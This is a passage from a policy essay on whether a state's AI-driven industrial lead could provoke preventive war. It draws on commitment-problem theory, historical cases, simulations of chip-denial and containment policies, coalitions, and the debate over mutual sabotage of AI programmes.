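The leader can't give away more than the 1 unit available each year, so if the follower's fall takes three years, it is still too fast for peace. Krainin (2015) finds more generally that fairly slow shifts can cause war if they persist, sometimes only after a delay. If the fall takes four years, peace is possible, but the leader must hand over nearly everything at first. By the end, it gives the follower nothing. A leader that rises slowly enough can therefore come to dominate without the follower ever having a good moment to fight.

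Industrial growth is probably slow enough to allow this kind of peace. A two-year head start gives a lead of only about 1.7 to 1 after eight years. If each side's chance of winning a war is proportional to the square of its strength, a rule loosely based on Lanchester's law, the follower's chance would fall from 50% to 26% over those eight years, an average of three percentage points a year. With the costs in the example, the two sides could still reach a bargain if the follower's chance fell by almost seven points a year.

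Rearmament could be much faster. A leader that quadrupled its output in eight years while its rival's stayed flat might have an arsenal only a third larger than its rival's, but could then double it in about eight months. By the same rule, the follower's chance of winning would drop from 36% to 12% in those months. The most dangerous time may therefore be just before the leader converts its factories to arms production, when the follower can see the buildup coming and still has a reasonable chance of winning.

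The follower could rearm too. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, doubts that economic shocks usually cause equally large shifts in military power, because a state can offset part of the shock by spending more of its output on arms. A follower with a quarter of the leader's output could do this for a while, but the effort might give it a different reason to go to war. Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if matching its rival's forces forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat.

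### Plenty of warning, but no obvious moment to act

Rivals could watch the build-out by satellite for years, so they would have time to respond and might even deter it. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, discusses work by Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that a rival that can clearly see a build-up can deter it by threatening war in advance. On this view, preventive war requires some uncertainty about what the other side is doing.

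The argument works better for weapons programmes than for industry. A government can give up a secret weapon with little loss to its people, but giving up an industrial explosion would mean giving up enormous wealth. Satellites can't show whether a government will use a factory to make excavators or armoured vehicles. And if both sides have nuclear weapons, a threat to start a war over the number of factories is hard to believe.

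Gradual growth also makes it tempting to wait. If the follower's chance of winning falls by three points a year, a year's delay lowers its expected winnings from a war by 0.3, while fighting would do it 1 unit of damage. Its government can reasonably decide each year to wait, until it is too weak to act.

Uncertainty about AI would make the decision even harder. None of the security experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed felt able to predict how AI would affect international security. One of them, the retired general Jack Shanahan, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers. Leaders who can't tell which advisers to believe are unlikely to start a war over projected robot production.

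### What declining powers have done

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Germany in 1914 is the standard example. Its leaders feared that Russia's growing army would soon leave Germany and Austria unable to resist Russian demands, and accepted a serious risk of a general war. According to the political scientist Levy, they wanted that war but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Fearon is more cautious, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but probably didn't cause it by itself.

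Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 fits the theory less well. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan were weak but rising before the Second World War, and that the usual models predict that rising states will keep the peace so they can go on growing. American policy may explain why Japan attacked anyway. The United States began a huge naval expansion in 1940 and in 1941 cut off the oil exports that Japan depended on. Japan then had to choose between fighting soon and running out of fuel, and it attacked a country with more than five times its output. A leader that cut off a growing rival's chips or machine tools could put that rival in a similar position.

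The best-known case of restraint is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. The United States produced about half of the world's industrial output and knew that a Soviet bomb would eventually end its monopoly. It didn't attack, although it had the motive the theory describes. A few officials and public figures called for an ultimatum or a preventive war, but the government never adopted the idea.

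The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had atomic bombs, largely because of the losses it expected in a war. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In 1949 an American military committee estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% without forcing a surrender. The Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun Western Europe. American leaders also thought they had more time before the Soviet Union built a bomb. The CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date, but the first Soviet test came in August 1949.

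The commitment problem hindered diplomacy over atomic weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have had to open itself to inspection first and trust the Americans to disarm later. It refused and continued its own programme.

So a very large lead in industry doesn't inevitably lead to war, even when the leader also has a temporary monopoly on the most powerful weapon. The case is weaker evidence about whether a follower would wait. The Soviet Union could be patient because it was catching up in the weapon that mattered most, but in a race by scale, the follower would expect its position to get worse.

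Rivals also have options between war and waiting. thezvi observes that governments have rarely launched preventive strikes, even when these would have made strategic sense. Trailing states have more often tried to slow the leader down, sabotage its programmes or find allies.

### How late could a follower act?

To test how late a follower can act and still stop a leader from pulling far ahead, Sytsma reruns the RAND model simulations that ended with the leader 100 times richer than the follower. Each rerun starts from the moment the leader became five times richer and adds a policy against the leader that lasts until the end of the 20 years.

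One policy, "full-stack denial", limits the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into new hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's technology, for example through technical standards and purchasing rules. Each policy comes in three strengths. The table shows how often each version prevented a hundredfold gap and, where it failed, how long it delayed one.

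| Policy | Prevented, without self-improving AI | Delay | Prevented, with self-improving AI | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 30.1% | 2.6 years | 3.0% | 0.4 years |
| Medium denial | 67.5% | 4.9 years | 6.2% | 0.9 years |
| Strong denial | 92.8% | 6.9 years | 11.5% | 1.3 years |
| Weak containment | 9.6% | 0.4 years | 0.3% | none |
| Medium containment | 14.5% | 0.8 years | 0.6% | none |
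| Strong containment | 19.3% | 1.3 years | 0.8% | 0.1 years |

If AI capabilities plateau, the relevant results are those without self-improving AI, and they are encouraging for the follower. But they rest on only about 80 runs, and preventing a hundredfold gap is a low standard. After medium denial, the leader still ended up at least 50 times richer than the follower in about two-fifths of these runs.

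Denial works because it weakens several parts of the loop at once. Suppose hardware is scarce, learning from use (β) is 0.3, spending on hardware (μ) is 0.1, and the gaps in technology and hardware would each close at 0.2 a year if nothing renewed them. The lead grows because βμ is 0.03, above the threshold of 0.02 needed to overcome this closing. Medium denial lowers βμ to about 0.019 and raises the threshold to about 0.034, so the lead begins to shrink.

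Acting before the gap reaches fivefold helps most when AI improves itself. In that case, strong denial prevents about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it starts early, compared with 11.5% if it starts at the fivefold point. Without self-improving AI, delay makes weak and medium denial less effective but hardly affects strong denial, as long as it still starts early. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force. That seems right for self-improving AI but doubtful if AI plateaus, because strong denial then succeeds three times as often as weak denial, even when both start at the fivefold point.

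The experiment doesn't show how a follower could impose such a policy. By the time the follower acts, it is only a fifth as rich as the leader, yet it has to restrict the leader's supply of chips and equipment. It would need allies to do this unless it controlled something the leader couldn't replace.

### Coalitions against the leader

As long as the leader produces less than half of world output, the other countries could outgrow it together or fight it together. Suppose the leader has 40% of the world's military strength and three rivals have 20% each. If chances of winning are again proportional to the square of strength, the leader would have a 31% chance of defeating all three. If one rival joined the leader, the two of them would have a 69% chance of defeating the other two.

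A single change of alliance could shift power more in a week than industrial growth would in several years. Powell notes that most models of war include only two sides, even though a third could change the balance between them dramatically by realigning. The supporting evidence comes from James Fearon and David Laitin's study of 30 randomly chosen civil wars. They found that changes in foreign support often coincided with the end of the fighting, but alliances between large industrial states may well work differently.

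A coalition is hard to hold together because each member would like the others to pay for it. The leader can also offer any one member a better deal than the coalition can, such as cheap robots or a guarantee of that member's borders. A member that accepted would then face the commitment problem itself, since the leader might withdraw the offer once the coalition had collapsed.

Coalitions can also take a long time to form. France and Russia became allies in 1894, partly out of fear of Germany, but Britain didn't settle its disputes with France until 1904 and with Russia until 1907. A leader's economy might double twice in that time. Governments might move faster if they could see the leader's factories multiplying, but slow early growth would give them little reason to hurry.

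A coalition would also need enough computing power. A coalition against the United States or China would be badly short of AI workers unless it included the other country, because those two have most of the world's AI chips.

The leader may be able to prevent a coalition by giving up some of its advantage. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to limit its new strength or transfer some of it to others, because this may save it from attack. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. After 1945 the United States spent about $13 billion rebuilding Western Europe, which helped reduce its own share of world output but also gave it strong allies with little wish to join a coalition against it.

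### Mutual sabotage

A follower without enough allies could try to damage the leader's AI programme directly. If every major power threatened to do this, they would be in the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call "mutual assured AI malfunction". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this standoff may arise by default, with states escalating from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres. The standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the others were doing and had the means to stop it.

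Critics doubt both conditions. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that AI lacks the conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective, because red lines are unclear and it is hard to tell who carried out an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that rivals couldn't monitor the proposed red lines and might not believe the threats. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a key actor might not understand the threat, and that the arrangement would probably be temporary because better chips and algorithms keep making AI easier to build.

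In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that sabotage can work without retaliation or a known attacker, because its purpose is to stop the project. They compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They also argue that red lines can be somewhat vague and still deter, as with American threats to answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Their main red line is AI that develops its own successors without human help.

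If AI capabilities plateau, that red line loses most of its purpose. Hendrycks and Khoja describe ordinary military gaps as "costly but bearable", which suggests they don't expect states to risk war over a lead in factories. But a lead in scale could become unbearable if it kept growing.

Industrial growth is easier to observe than an AI training run but much harder to sabotage. A leader whose output doubles in five and a half years grows by about 13% a year. To stop that growth by destroying capital at random, a rival would have to destroy roughly 12% of it every year. For the United States today, that would be about $6 trillion of buildings and equipment, and destroying that much would be an act of war. Attacks on a few bottlenecks, such as chip plants and transformer factories, would do far more damage for their size, but the leader could retaliate in kind and could rebuild more easily.

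A military red line would suit a race by scale better. A follower could announce, for example, that it would attack orbital interceptors if the leader deployed more than a certain number. Satellites are easy to count, and the threat would be more credible than one to bomb civilian factories because the follower would be defending its nuclear deterrent. The leader could still become much richer than everyone else, but it would have to stop adding interceptors before it could safely disarm its rival.
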